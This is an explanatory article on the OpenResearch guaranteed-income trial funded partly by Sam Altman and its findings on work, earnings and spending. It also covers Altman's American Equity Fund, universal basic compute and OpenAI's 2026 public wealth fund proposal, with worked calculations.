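# The OpenResearch cash study and the debate over AI-driven job loss

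## Why did Sam Altman fund a cash study, and what did it find?

The OpenResearch study was a randomised trial of unconditional cash transfers, which have no work requirement or spending rules. It is also called the Unconditional Cash Study or the OpenResearch Unconditional Income Study (ORUS). From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month, while a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. OpenResearch, the nonprofit that ran the study, got much of its funding from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and from OpenAI's own nonprofit arm. Since at least 2016, Altman had expected technology to eliminate jobs while creating great wealth. He later proposed ways of sharing that wealth, beginning with the American Equity Fund in 2021.

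The trial tested a guaranteed income, which is regular unconditional cash for a chosen group only, in this case people on low incomes in Dallas and Chicago. News stories often call it a test of universal basic income (UBI), which goes to everyone, whatever their income or work.

### From a blog post to a trial

In January 2016 Altman was president of Y Combinator, a firm that funds and coaches start-ups. That month he advertised for one researcher to spend five years giving a group of Americans enough money to live on and studying what happened (Altman 2016, *Basic Income*). He was fairly confident that the country would adopt some version of basic income as technology kept eliminating traditional jobs, and he thought it wise to collect data early. He wrote about technology in general and did not mention AI.

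Altman wanted to know whether people who received cash would "sit around and play video games" or "create new things," whether they would be happy, and whether they would create more economic value than they received. He left the effect on the cost of living outside the study's scope.

More than 1,000 people applied for the job. It went to Elizabeth Rhodes, who had just finished a joint doctorate in social work and political science. *Moving Forward on Basic Income* (Altman, 2016), a post signed by Altman, Rhodes and a colleague, Matt Krisiloff, announced a pilot in Oakland, California, to practise paying people, collecting data and drawing a random sample. They argued that basic income looks expensive today, but that a world in which technology has replaced existing jobs should also have abundant resources and a much lower cost of living.

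The pilot paid a handful of people between $1,000 and $2,000, according to Business Insider's *One of the biggest VCs in Silicon Valley thinks he's found a way to unite liberals and conservatives over basic income*, which also described a follow-up with roughly 100 recipients in two states. Altman acknowledged that people might stop working. The eventual trial had ten times as many recipients and lasted three years rather than five. By then the project had left Y Combinator and become OpenResearch, which is not part of OpenAI.

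### Who paid

Published accounts of the funding differ. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO's basic income recipients spend more on food, rent, and helping others* lists $14 million from Altman, $15 million from Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey and $6.5 million from Sid Sijbrandij, co-founder of the software company GitLab, with a total of $45 million distributed. The San Francisco Chronicle (2024) reported that OpenResearch had received a combined total of more than $20 million from Altman and OpenAI's nonprofit arm. Baggott (2024) wrote in *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*, a University of Toronto article, that $24 million of the almost $40 million in transfers came from OpenAI through OpenResearch.

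These sums fit together if the $24 million combines Altman's own $14 million with about $10 million from OpenAI's nonprofit. Adding Dorsey's and Sijbrandij's contributions then gives $45.5 million, close to The Decoder's total. This breakdown is inferred from the arithmetic, not taken from a published source. Paying 1,000 people $1,000 a month and 2,000 people $50 a month for 36 months comes to $39.6 million, which matches the "almost $40 million" figure. The $50 a month that everyone received during enrolment and the fees for answering surveys may account for some of the rest.

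TechCrunch's *The nonprofits accelerating Sam Altman's AI vision* (2023) describes tax filings that support the claim that OpenAI's nonprofit put money into basic income pilots. Baggott says separate grants covered the research costs, including money from the US National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation.

### How the trial worked

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) is the main source for the results on work. It is a working paper that the team has revised several times. Two of its six authors work at OpenResearch and the others at universities. They registered their planned analyses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

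Participants were 21 to 40 years old, with 2019 household incomes of no more than 300 per cent of the federal poverty line. The average income was about $29,900, so $1,000 a month raised it by roughly 40 per cent. Most joined after receiving a letter that offered "$50 or more" a month, so nobody signed up expecting $1,000. All 3,000 began on $50. The researchers then grouped similar people into small blocks and randomly chose one in three for the $1,000 payments. Response rates were 97 per cent in the survey halfway through and 96 per cent in the one near the end.

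Randomisation matters because people who get extra money in ordinary life differ from people who don't. They may have worked harder, say, or fallen ill and claimed a benefit. A lottery removes such differences on average, so that a later gap between the groups reflects the cash and not the kind of person who received it. The basic equation is

Y = α + β·Treated + γX + ε

where Y is an outcome such as hours worked, Treated is 1 for people on $1,000 and 0 for people on $50, and X holds background characteristics that sharpen the estimate. The number of interest is β, the effect of an extra $950 a month. The team gave later surveys more weight than early ones, partly to catch slow-building effects and partly to get away from the pandemic.

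The design also narrows down which effect of cash β measures, because recipients got the same $1,000 however much they earned. Most American cash benefits shrink as earnings rise, so a recipient who works an extra hour keeps less of the pay. In this study, an hour of work paid the same as before, so any change in working came from having more money, which economists call the income effect. Vivalt told Baggott that if people worked less it was "purely an income effect", and likened the results to studies of lottery winners.

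The study mostly isolated the effect of the cash from changes in other benefits. A new Illinois law protected many participants' benefits, but some recipients in Texas may have temporarily lost food assistance. Vivalt and colleagues found no significant change in benefits overall.

### The effect on work and earnings

In the January 2026 revision, Vivalt and colleagues estimate that the transfers lowered recipients' own income from all other sources by about $1,800 a year, or 5.4 per cent of the control group's average. Labour market participation fell by 4.1 percentage points, from a base of 63 per cent. The study counts only employed people as participating, so it excludes unemployed people who are looking for work. Recipients' hours fell by 1 to 2 a week, and their partners' hours fell by about as much.

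All of these results are differences between two groups whose circumstances were improving. Participants enrolled during the pandemic, when many of them were out of work. According to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, a summary of the 2024 results, recipients' average individual income rose from $21,355 when they enrolled to $36,278 in the third year, excluding the transfers. The control group averaged $38,167 that year. Including the transfers, recipients had about $10,000 a year more than the control group.

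Household income excluding the transfers fell by about 28 cents for each extra dollar received, though the researchers call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. When participants were asked for a single total, their answers implied a household loss of $4,300 a year. The same kind of question had exaggerated the fall in their own income compared with itemised answers and official records, so the researchers scaled the household loss down in proportion, to about $3,200, and divided it by the $11,400 a year of extra cash. The $1,800 figure also combines several estimates, and the largest, a $1,600 drop in wages, has a standard error of $900. The evidence for the drop in participation is stronger, and the result remains statistically significant after the team corrects for testing many outcomes at once.

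Early press coverage of the study gave smaller numbers. Reason (2024) reported that income fell by about $1,500 a year, labor force participation by two percentage points, and work by 1.3 hours a week. Those figures matched the July 2024 version of the paper, in which Vivalt and colleagues relied on surveys alone for income and employment. Later versions also use state unemployment insurance records, which contain the wages that employers report every quarter.

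| Version | Individual income, per year | Participation | Hours per week | Household income, per dollar received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | −$1,500 | −2.0 points | −1.3 to −1.4 | −21 cents or more |
| January 2025 | −$2,000 | −3.9 points | −1 to −2 | −29 cents |
| September 2025 | −$1,800 | −3.9 points | −1 to −2 | −29 cents |
| January 2026 | −$1,800 | −4.1 points | −1 to −2 | −28 cents |

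The survey estimate of the drop in participation has hardly changed, from 2.0 points in 2024 to 2.3 now. The state records alone show a drop of 6.6 points. The team's headline figure of 4.1 points combines those records with survey answers from people who did not agree to share their records.

It is not clear why the records show a bigger drop than the surveys. The records miss freelance and gig work, so recipients who had moved into such jobs would wrongly appear to have stopped working, but Vivalt and colleagues found little sign of such moves. The surveys are noisier, and recipients may have understated how much they had cut back. A companion paper led by the political scientist David Broockman found that the cash made people value work more and think worse of those who do not work, which would give them some reason to underreport their own cutbacks. The records are also incomplete, since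 the researchers could match only 71 per cent of consenting participants in Illinois and 73 per cent in Texas.

Most of the reduction came from people being out of work altogether, not from workers cutting their hours or giving up a second job. It grew over the second and third years, then shrank towards the end as recipients looked harder for work. After the payments stopped, the gap in the state records was smaller still and no longer statistically significant.

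The results also varied considerably between groups. In OpenResearch's 2024 summary, recipients under 30 were about 4 percentage points less likely to be employed, while those over 30 showed no significant change. Single parents worked 2.8 fewer hours a week. These comparisons are exploratory, and none remains statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Recipients who started with higher household incomes appear to have reduced work more than the poorest did, a pattern also found among lottery winners.

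### Time between jobs, and what came of it

For someone who has lost a job, the results on job search matter more than the average drop in hours. Recipients' periods without work lasted 0.8 months longer than those in the control group, which averaged 7.8 months. In the 2024 version, the difference was 1.1 months. Recipients were more likely than the control group to search and apply for work, but they sent about 0.8 fewer applications over three months than the control group, which averaged 5.5.

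The study found no improvement in the quality of recipients' jobs, although OpenResearch's summary describes recipients as more selective, which suggests the money let them hold out for something better. The researchers measured job quality with 35 items, including pay, benefits, training, stability and treatment by supervisors. Average wages were 13 cents an hour lower, and the data rule out a gain of more than 58 cents. Better matches whose benefits take more than three years to appear would not show up in these figures. Some individuals did move to better work, including Lisa, a woman OpenResearch interviewed, who used the cash to take a lower-paid job with prospects and was earning close to six figures two years later.

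The team surveyed economists beforehand. Researchers affiliated with the National Bureau of Economic Research came fairly close on hours and employment, but they wrongly predicted higher wages and less job search.

Recipients were more willing to take financial risks and more interested in starting a company, but the increase in actually starting one was tiny and not statistically significant. An effect of up to 2.5 percentage points remains possible. The 19th (2024) reported that by the third year, Black recipients were 26 per cent and women 15 per cent more likely than their counterparts on $50 to have started or helped start a business. For business activity, the team had planned to compare people only by age and education, so the results by race and sex are better treated as leads to follow up. The ventures were mostly small, such as printing T-shirts or buying a vending machine for a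 block of flats.

The cash also had no significant effect on whether participants gained a degree, though those in their twenties may have studied somewhat more. Altman had asked whether recipients would create more value than they received. The three-year evidence suggests they did not, at least as measured by earnings, businesses or qualifications. Effects on participants' children might take decades to appear.

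The evidence on his question about video games is mixed. In time diaries kept on a phone app, recipients reported working about 1.4 fewer hours a week, and they spent the largest share of the freed time on leisure. Time spent on childcare did not change measurably. Shawn, a recipient who was working 72 hours a week when he enrolled, told OpenResearch's interviewers, "[I] haven't really been doing anything but playing a game really." Another recipient, Nathan, halved his 50-hour week to be with his four-year-old son.

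### Spending, well-being and attitudes to work

Recipients reported spending $284 a month more than the control group, about 30 per cent of the extra cash. Nearly half of that went on everyday goods and services such as food, utilities and transport. The rest went on housing, cars, household goods, health, education, children, and help for family and friends. Vivalt told Baggott that perhaps 1 per cent of the transfers went on gambling, smoking or alcohol.

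Reported spending accounts for 30 cents of each dollar and forgone household income for another 28, leaving more than 40 cents unaccounted for, yet recipients' net worth barely changed. Because people routinely under-report what they spend, Vivalt and colleagues conclude that recipients used up nearly all the money as they received it, through higher spending or less work. Under standard economic theory, they would have saved about 90 per cent of it for the years after the payments ended.

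In the first year, recipients were happier on every measure the team used. By the second year, the gains had shrunk and were no longer statistically significant, and by the end the estimates were slightly, but not significantly, below zero. Mental health followed the same pattern in a companion paper, and physical health did not improve.

Recipients came to value work more but, on average, did less of it. These can both be true if the recipients could now afford to turn down some of the work on offer. Among those looking for a job, OpenResearch found that recipients were 5.5 percentage points more likely to insist on interesting or meaningful work, although the result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Vivalt and colleagues emphasize that as income rises, people soon value an hour off more than what another hour's pay would buy, "at least given the kind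 of work available to our sample".

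## How would the American Equity Fund have shared AI wealth?

Altman (2021) proposed the American Equity Fund in his essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, which he posted on 16 March, in the trial's fifth month of payments. The fund would tax large companies and land, and pay every adult citizen a share of the proceeds each year. He offered it as a "conversation starter", but he gave rates and safeguards, and estimated that each adult would receive about $13,500 a year within a decade.

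### The case for taxing companies and land

The title refers to Moore's law, the observation that computer chips doubled in power for the same price about every two years. Altman expected AI to make most goods and services cheaper in a similar way. He argued that as software took over more of people's work, the price of many kinds of labour would fall toward zero. Goods would get cheaper too, because labour is the main cost at many stages of production. His example is a house that robots build on land the buyer already owns, using materials from the site and solar power. It would cost little more than renting the robots, and robots made by other robots would be cheap to rent.

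Falling wages hurt people who live by their work, even though everyone benefits from falling prices. Altman expected wealth to collect in companies, especially those using AI, and in land, because its supply is fixed. He thought income tax would work poorly in these conditions, since many future jobs would create little of what now counts as economic value. He therefore proposed that governments tax companies and land instead, and use the revenue to make every citizen an owner. OpenAI repeated the case for moving taxes from labour to capital in a paper covered by Fortune (2026).

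William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, debated the essay with Altman at a seminar run by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. In GovAI's transcript, *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022), Gale agreed that income tax falls increasingly on labour and would be a poor way to raise the money. He was less sure that everything would get cheaper. A haircut takes about as long as it did 300 years ago, and health care and education also depend heavily on human time. Altman most wanted to bring down the costs of those two and housing.

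In his 2021 interview with Altman, *How Machine Intelligence Will Reshape Wealth And Power*, the journalist Ezra Klein made a similar point about housing, which he regards as mainly a zoning problem. Altman conceded that technology was "necessary, but not sufficient". If Gale and Klein are right, the fund could still work, because AI could enrich companies without making homes cheaper. But the payments would buy much less than Altman hoped.

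He expected people to keep working. At the seminar he predicted that they would find new things to do that others value, though not jobs we would now consider economically necessary. He also told the audience to take his technological predictions seriously but said his economic ones were "probably bad".

### An earlier version

Altman had already proposed a national dividend in *American Equity*, a post that Quartz dates to 27 November 2017. Every adult citizen would receive an annual share of US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year. Payments would start at a few hundred dollars and rise to a total of 10 to 20 per cent of GDP by the time GDP per person had doubled. He wrote that automation would by default concentrate wealth, and therefore power, "in a tiny number of hands".

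The post said little about funding except in a footnote, which suggested taxing capital and labour at the same rates and eventually replacing some aid programmes. HackerNoon's *Re: Sam Altman's American Equity* objected that GDP is an accounting measure and so cannot be handed out, and asked why Altman had not tried the idea at OpenAI first. The 2021 essay addressed the first objection by naming the assets to tax.

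### How the fund would work

Companies above a certain value, which Altman left open, would owe 2.5 per cent of their market value each year and pay it in shares. The easiest way would be to issue new ones, so a company with a billion shares would give the fund about 25 million more. It would spend no cash, but each existing share would represent a slightly smaller part of the business. This dilution puts the cost on shareholders, as LPE Project points out about a later bill from Senator Bernie Sanders. If a company did this every year, its original shareholders would own about 78 per cent of it after ten years and about half after 27.

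Private companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue could let the tax build up for a limited number of years until they went public, or eventually pay it in cash. Without such a rule, companies would have a reason to stay private.

Landowners would pay 2.5 per cent of the value of privately held land each year, in dollars. Altman took this half of the plan from Henry George, a nineteenth-century American political economist. George argued that land gains value mostly from what other people do around it, such as building railways and opening shops, so the public has a fair claim to some of the gain. Altman was quietly promoting George's ideas on a world tour in 2023, according to a Time profile cited in Asterisk's *The Georgist Roots of American Libertarianism*.

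The fund would pay every citizen over 18 each year in dollars and shares, to use as they liked. Altman's estimate divides a full year's tax among the population, so the fund would build up no reserve.

He added three safeguards:

- The full 2.5 per cent rates would apply only once GDP had grown by 50 per cent after the law passed. Small payments would start sooner, to get people used to the idea.
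- A constitutional amendment would set the permitted range of the tax, so that voters could not keep awarding themselves more.
- Nobody could sell, borrow against or pledge their future payments.

The last rule covers future payments but not shares people have already received. A recipient could sell those at once, which would turn the fund into something close to a cash benefit. Gale thought people would be more likely to keep shares than to save cash, and that this could build wealth over ten or twenty years, though he expected little difference in the short run. Altman cared more about how owning shares would affect people's attitudes. He said someone who gets $3,000 in cash may resent Amazon's founder when the company's share price jumps, while someone who gets a share will be pleased.

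### Checking the $13,500

Altman started with $50 trillion of US companies and $30 trillion of land, not counting buildings. He assumed that both would double in ten years and that the tax would then knock 15 per cent off their value. For 250 million adults, the sum is

($100 trillion + $60 trillion) × 0.85 × 0.025 ÷ 250 million = $13,600

which he gives as "about $13,500". Roughly $8,500 of it would come from companies, in shares, and $5,100 from land, in dollars.

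The result depends heavily on growth. Doubling in ten years requires growth of 7.2 per cent a year, which Altman admits is faster than land values have risen in the past.

| Change in value over ten years | Price drop from the tax | Yearly payment per adult |
|---|---|---|
| Companies and land both double | 15% | $13,600 |
| Companies double, land rises by half | 15% | $12,300 |
| Both rise by half | 15% | $10,200 |
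| Neither rises | 15% | $6,800 |
| Both double | 38% | $9,800 |

The assumption about companies has held up so far. According to Siblis Research's *Total market value of the U.S. stock market* (2026), listed US companies were worth $40.7 trillion at the end of 2020 and $52.3 trillion a year later, so $50 trillion was a little high for March 2021. By 30 September 2026 they had reached $78.7 trillion, compared with the roughly $73 trillion that steady growth from Altman's starting point would have produced. They now need to grow by only about 5.5 per cent a year to reach $100 trillion by March 2031. SIFMA (2026), a securities industry trade association, gives a total of $68.9 trillion for the end of 2025, almost the same as Siblis Research's.

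The 15 per cent price drop is harder to defend. Four months after Altman's essay, the Berkeley economists Saez and Zucman (2021) proposed a similar tax in *A Wealth Tax on Corporations' Stock*, also payable in shares but at 0.2 per cent a year. They reason that buyers will pay less for a share if part of its return goes in tax every year. If investors want a 4 per cent return, a 0.2 per cent tax lowers the price by about 0.2 ÷ 4, or 5 per cent. For a larger tax, the calculation has to allow for the tax bill shrinking as the price falls. At 2.5 per cent, the drop is 2.5 ÷ (4 + 2.5), or 38 per cent, as in the last row of the table. The drop would be Altman's 15 per cent only if investors wanted a return of about 14 per cent. A slow phase-in would reduce the initial fall, but 15 per cent still looks optimistic.

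Paying $13,500 on Altman's schedule would also require faster growth than in the recent past. He notes that the US economy grew by 50 per cent in the 13 years to 2019. At that pace, the full tax rates would still not apply after ten years, even if Congress had passed the law the day he published.

The $13,500 figure depended less on AI than news coverage suggested. CNBC, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman*, described the payment as coming from AI's "windfall". But Altman assumed that companies would grow at the past century's average rate, and wrote that the dividend could be much higher if AI sped up growth. Of the assumptions behind the figure, only the one about land relied on AI, since he expected investors to want more of a scarce asset. He also expected AI to lower prices, so the money would buy more. If prices instead rose by 2 per cent a year, $13,500 after ten years would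 be worth about $11,100 in 2021 money.

### The fund and the trial

The fund's $13,500 a year is close to the $12,000 a year that recipients in the OpenResearch study got. Altman could not have based his plan on the study's findings, because the first results came out in July 2024, after he published his essay. The essay does not mention the study.

The trial's payments were fixed and temporary and went only to people on low incomes, while the fund would pay all adult citizens for life. The fund's payments would also rise and fall with the markets. Listed US companies lost 22 per cent of their value in 2022, which would have shrunk the share portion of the payment. Only about $5,100 of the $13,500 would arrive as cash, so a recipient who needed help with the rent might have to sell shares, perhaps when prices were low.

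A lifelong payment is worth far more in total than a three-year one, so it could lead people to cut back on work more than the trial's recipients did. No tax paid for the trial, so it did not test how companies and landowners would respond to one. It also could not test what happens to prices when everyone gets the money, because it paid only 1,000 people. One commenter on Slashdot joked about raising rents by $13,500. A land tax of 2.5 per cent a year would slowly recover part of such an increase, because higher rents make land more valuable.

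### Objections to the plan

Gale liked the idea of making everyone an owner but worried that if the government taxed only some kinds of wealth, people would move their money into others, such as gold, art and yachts. Altman replied that he had chosen companies and land because they are easier to tax and because he expected most future wealth to come from them. He was content to leave out boats because they do not grow in value.

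Unlike shares in listed companies, most plots of land don't have a daily market price. Altman suggested that either federal assessors or the local governments that already value property for tax could value the land. If too many sales in an area were far above or below the official values, the remaining properties would be revalued. He accepted that separating the value of land from that of buildings might be too difficult, in which case the government could tax both together at a lower rate. He later gave early funding to ValueBase, a company that helps governments introduce land value taxes, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 290*.

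The essay does not deal with landowners who are short of cash. Saez and Zucman note that property taxes are among the most disliked taxes because an owner cannot hand over a small piece of a house. Someone with land worth $300,000 would owe $7,500 a year in dollars and get back about $5,100 in dollars, with the rest of the payment in shares. Altman would have let private companies postpone their tax, but he did not propose the same for homeowners.

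Altman himself raised one objection about investment. Profits that a company keeps and reinvests add to its market value, and so to its tax bill each year, while profits it pays out to shareholders do not. He called this a "larger problem" than companies moving abroad and offered no solution beyond saying that the rate must stay well below companies' average growth. Saez and Zucman add that a tax on shares encourages companies to borrow instead of issuing stock, and suggest taxing corporate bonds as well. This incentive matters more at Altman's rate of 2.5 per cent than at their 0.2 per cent.

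A land tax can also affect investment. *Some arguments against a land value tax* quotes the economics writer Charles Hooper, who argues that people create the value of a site by improving the land around it. A developer who owns a whole district would therefore raise the tax on every plot by building on one of them. Altman prefers to tax land without its buildings, which would exempt the new building but not the value it adds to neighbouring plots.

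To stop companies from moving abroad to avoid the tax, Altman proposed a "simple test" based on how much of their revenue comes from the United States. At the GovAI seminar, the philosopher Robert Long said he could not see how it would work. Altman answered that companies already report revenue by region. He hoped that all countries would eventually agree on one rate, but called this "probably a pipe dream". Gale thought the problem could be solved, since the United States already taxes foreign companies on their US income. In a workable version by Saez and Zucman, each country taxes a foreign company in proportion to its local sales. At Altman's rate, a foreign company with 20 per cent of its sales in the United States would owe 0.5 per cent of its value a year.

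The fund would pay only Americans, even though AI could cost people their jobs anywhere. Jenny Xiao said at the seminar that many poorer countries had developed by offering cheap labour, which AI may make unnecessary. Altman agreed that the answer would eventually have to be global, and guessed, with low confidence, that low-wage countries might gain most from AI. Gale expected resources to flow toward the United States and Europe in the meantime.

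The economist Daniel Susskind was more concerned about solidarity, which he thinks depends on people feeling that everyone contributes. Payments to people who do not work could weaken it. Altman strongly agreed that this was a problem and hoped that AI would help people make art, games and other things for one another. Gale read the existing studies as showing only a small drop in work, and suggested adding a wage subsidy to draw people into jobs.

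Klein doubted that the plan could become law, because if AI made the owners of companies and land more powerful, they would be better able to block a tax on those assets. Altman argued that handing out shares would also transfer power over time, but Klein replied that power would have to shift before the policy could pass. Altman had written that politicians who backed the fund early would become "enormously popular", but he told Klein that if there was "a big bug" in his thinking, this political obstacle was probably it.

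## Why did Altman move from cash toward compute and ownership?

Altman said he looked beyond cash because of how AI was developing. In 2024 he wondered whether people should get a share of an AI model's computing capacity instead of a fixed sum of money, and by 2026 he was arguing for collective ownership of compute or company shares. His American Equity Fund of 2021 would already have paid people partly in shares, so the change is smaller than it sounds. He does not appear to have cited the OpenResearch study's results as a reason.

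### A slice of GPT-7

Altman suggested universal basic compute in May 2024 on *All-In*, a podcast about technology and business. Compute is the processing capacity needed to train and run AI models. One of the hosts had asked Altman about jobs and his basic income study. Altman said the study's results would come out "very soon", and they came out two months later.

Altman began thinking about basic income in 2016, around the time he started to take AI seriously, according to Swell AI's *Transcript for In conversation with Sam Altman*. He disliked how government had handled most policies for poor people, and he believed that people given money would make good decisions. He still thought cash might help, though not solve every problem, and he wondered aloud whether there was something better. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People* quotes his suggestion that everybody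 "gets like a slice of GPT-7's compute", at a time when OpenAI had only reached GPT-4. People could use their share, resell it or donate it to cancer research.

Altman did not say how much compute people would get or who would pay for it, and the hosts moved on to his brief dismissal from OpenAI in 2023. The idea fit a prediction he had made in an earlier interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, that compute would become "the currency of the future".

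### What a share of compute would be worth

An AI company could donate the compute, or a government could buy it and hand it out. A law could require companies to give up part of their capacity, which would amount to a tax paid in computing. In each case, the recipient would have a claim on data centres that a company owns and runs.

People can't store an idle hour on a processor, so they would probably hold credits to use later. The obvious unit for these credits is the token, a fragment of text, often shorter than a word, that AI companies use to measure and charge for usage. At the investment firm BlackRock's infrastructure summit in March 2026, Altman described AI as a utility like electricity or water that people would buy "on a meter" (transcript in Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*).

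Buyers would not pay more for a second-hand token than the supplier charges for a new one, unless the supplier had run out. The supplier's price would therefore cap the resale price of the credits, and any price cut would lower that cap. Altman told the summit that he hoped to make intelligence "too cheap to meter". He also said the cost of getting the same answer to a hard problem had dropped about 1,000-fold in roughly 16 months, between OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, and GPT-5.4.

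Suppose a woman receives credits for 100 million tokens a month. She has no use for them and sells them all through a broker who keeps 10 per cent. Her rent is $900.

| What happens | Tokens per month | Price per million | Cash after the fee | Left after rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 million | $10 | $900 | $0 |
| A shortage raises the price by half | 100 million | $15 | $1,350 | $450 |
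| The price falls by 80% | 100 million | $2 | $180 | −$720 |
| The price falls by 80%, but she holds a fixed share of a supply that has grown tenfold | 1 billion | $2 | $1,800 | $900 |

For her, the grant is a cash payment whose size depends on the token market. It covers her rent at first, but only a fifth of it after the price drops. If millions of people who had lost their jobs sold their credits in the same month, the price would fall further.

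The last row shows why it matters whether people get a fixed number of tokens or a fixed share of all capacity. Tokens can become very cheap while the industry's total sales keep growing. Altman told CNBC (2026) that token prices were falling, but "not as fast as the desire to use those tokens" was rising. If he is right, a share of total capacity could hold its value. In the example, the price falls by four-fifths, so the share holds its value if supply grows at least fivefold. A slice of one model, such as GPT-7, would lose that protection once customers moved to its successor.

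A cash grant of the same value would be more flexible, because people could spend it on AI or rent without having to sell compute first. The most plausible advantage of compute is protection against a shortage. Altman warned at the BlackRock summit that if companies cannot build enough capacity, the price "gets really high and it kind of goes to rich people". Someone with an allotment of compute could still use AI, or sell the allotment at the high price, while a fixed sum of money would buy less and less AI. A share of capacity could also become more valuable as the AI economy grows, whereas a cash benefit stays the same until lawmakers raise it. On *All-In*, Altman said the attraction was that people would own "part of the productivity".

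Compute credits offer the most protection if AI stays scarce. If Altman succeeds in making AI abundant, people will have plenty of it, but their credits will do little to help them pay rent.

Critics also worry about dependence on the supplier. Weeks argues in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* that private schemes such as compute credits risk replacing "democratic citizenship with corporate dependency", and that real redistribution requires public legislation and progressive taxes. A supplier could raise its prices, retire a model or close someone's account, and the recipient would have no vote on these decisions. A law could reduce this risk by making every large AI company honour the same credits. The government would then be running an ordinary benefit, except that recipients would get credits with a volatile value instead of cash.

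### A trillion tokens each

Altman returned to the idea in a July 2025 interview with the comedian Theo Von. He doubted that just receiving monthly cheques would be good for people. According to Rude Vulture's *Sam Altman explains how people will generate wealth if AI does everything*, he wanted "an ownership share in whatever the AI creates", so that he would feel part of something that grows in value. He imagined dividing some of the world's AI capacity equally among all eight billion people, as a kind of "universal basic wealth". Each person would get a trillion tokens to use, trade or pool with others.

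Harvey (2025) wrote in *Sam Altman’s Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild* that the conversation "felt more like therapy than tech talk", and Altman's figure of a trillion tokens per person was not costed. Even at $1 per million tokens, each grant would be worth $1 million, and eight billion grants would be worth $8 quadrillion, dozens of times the world's annual economic output. For each grant to be worth $12,000, the same as a year of payments in the OpenResearch study, the price would have to be about 1.2 cents per million tokens.

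Altman's two suggestions to Von were a trillion tokens and an ownership share in what AI creates. The number of tokens is fixed, so their resale value would shrink as tokens got cheaper. The ownership share could gain value even as prices fell, and Altman went on to develop that idea.

### OpenAI's public wealth fund

On 6 April 2026 OpenAI published a 13-page paper, introduced on its website as *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). One of its 20 ideas was a public wealth fund, a publicly owned pool of investments whose returns go to citizens or public spending. The Next Web (2026) reported that Altman told Axios the paper was a starting point, not a prescription.

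The fund would invest in AI companies and other businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. The paper leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out together where the money would come from. Gardels, in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, points to the company tax from Altman's American Equity Fund as a source. Unlike the trillion tokens, the paper's fund would cover one country, although The Decoder quotes a line in the paper that solutions "must ultimately be global".

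The paper also proposes a "Right to AI", meaning affordable access to AI and training in how to use it. OpenAI's summary, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, lists this separately from the fund. Universal basic compute was supposed to provide both access and income. With the two separated, someone who needs rent money would not have to find a buyer for unwanted tokens.

OpenAI also kept cash in its proposals. Its summary calls for making sure that unemployment insurance, food assistance and Social Security work properly. Extra cash, training and wage insurance would then start automatically when disruption from AI passed set thresholds.

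Futurism criticised the company for tying the public's wellbeing to the "boom-and-bust cycles of the tech industry" instead of expanding tested programmes such as UBI or unemployment insurance. The fund's exposure to those cycles is a fair worry, though investing beyond AI companies would reduce it. But Futurism overlooks the paper's proposals for the existing safety net.

Other critics questioned OpenAI's motives. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, pointed out that the company was presenting itself as a responsible steward while facing growing competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Gardels was also wary of self-interest, but he thought OpenAI's paper was more comprehensive than anything politicians had produced. He favours wider ownership because he expects AI to create wealth without creating jobs, with most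 of the gains going to those who "own the robots". He notes that the richest 10 per cent of Americans already hold 93 per cent of all shares.

OpenAI had received more than 400 responses by 9 June. It also offered research grants of up to $100,000 in cash and up to $1 million in credits for using its models.

Altman was blunter about cash a few weeks after the paper came out, when the Atlantic's chief executive, Nicholas Thompson, interviewed him for a podcast episode published on 29 April, *Sam Altman on Where AI Models Go Next, with Nicholas Thompson* (2026). JBizNews' *Sam Altman Put $14M Into Studying Universal Basic Income* quotes him as saying he no longer believed in universal basic income "as much as I once did". Weeks also quotes him as saying that a fixed payment "does not get at what we're really going to need" and that he now preferred collective ownership "in compute or in equities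 or something else", so compute had become one option among several.

On 1 June Altman told CNBC that it was "horrible" for AI companies to tell people that most jobs would disappear and they would get some basic income but have no real role. He had also become more hopeful about jobs, because the companies he knew that used AI most were also hiring most. If he is right, there is less need for a payment to replace lost wages. This affects the case for shared ownership less, since people could keep their jobs while most of the gains from AI went to shareholders.

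### How large a stake?

That same week Altman asked to meet Senator Bernie Sanders, who had just proposed that the public take a 50 per cent stake in AI companies and put the shares in a public wealth fund. They talked for nearly an hour in Sanders's office. According to people who knew about the conversation, Altman said he too wanted the public to own part of these companies but could not support 50 per cent (Cappelletti and Kim, 2026, *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking about public*). He offered to work with Sanders on the general idea. Sanders's spokesperson said Altman had not committed to any of the senator's main points.

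Sanders and Altman disagreed about control as well as money. Sanders wanted a half stake so that the public would have a say in the companies' decisions, whereas a small stake would bring in little besides dividends. Altman had said at the BlackRock summit that the rules for AI should come from "the will of the people working through the democratic process", but he was talking about laws and regulation, which do not require public ownership.

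In early talks with the Trump administration, Altman suggested a stake of about 5 per cent in OpenAI, according to a Financial Times report quoted in the blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*. He wanted other leading AI companies to do the same.

The payments from such a stake would be small. If the companies taking part were worth $5 trillion in total, a 5 per cent stake would be worth $250 billion, or $1,000 for each of 250 million adults. If the fund paid out 4 per cent of its value a year, each adult would get $40. Sanders's 50 per cent stake would pay each adult $400 a year. To match the study's $12,000 a year, the fund would need $75 trillion, nearly the value of all listed US companies.

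The Fulcrum also considers 5 per cent too little, and objects that Altman's plan is a one-off that would run out after ten years. It would prefer a permanent fund like Norway's, for which the government would sell ten-year Treasury notes every month and invest the proceeds for a decade. The fund would gain only if its investments earned more than the interest on the notes, and taxpayers would have to cover any shortfall.

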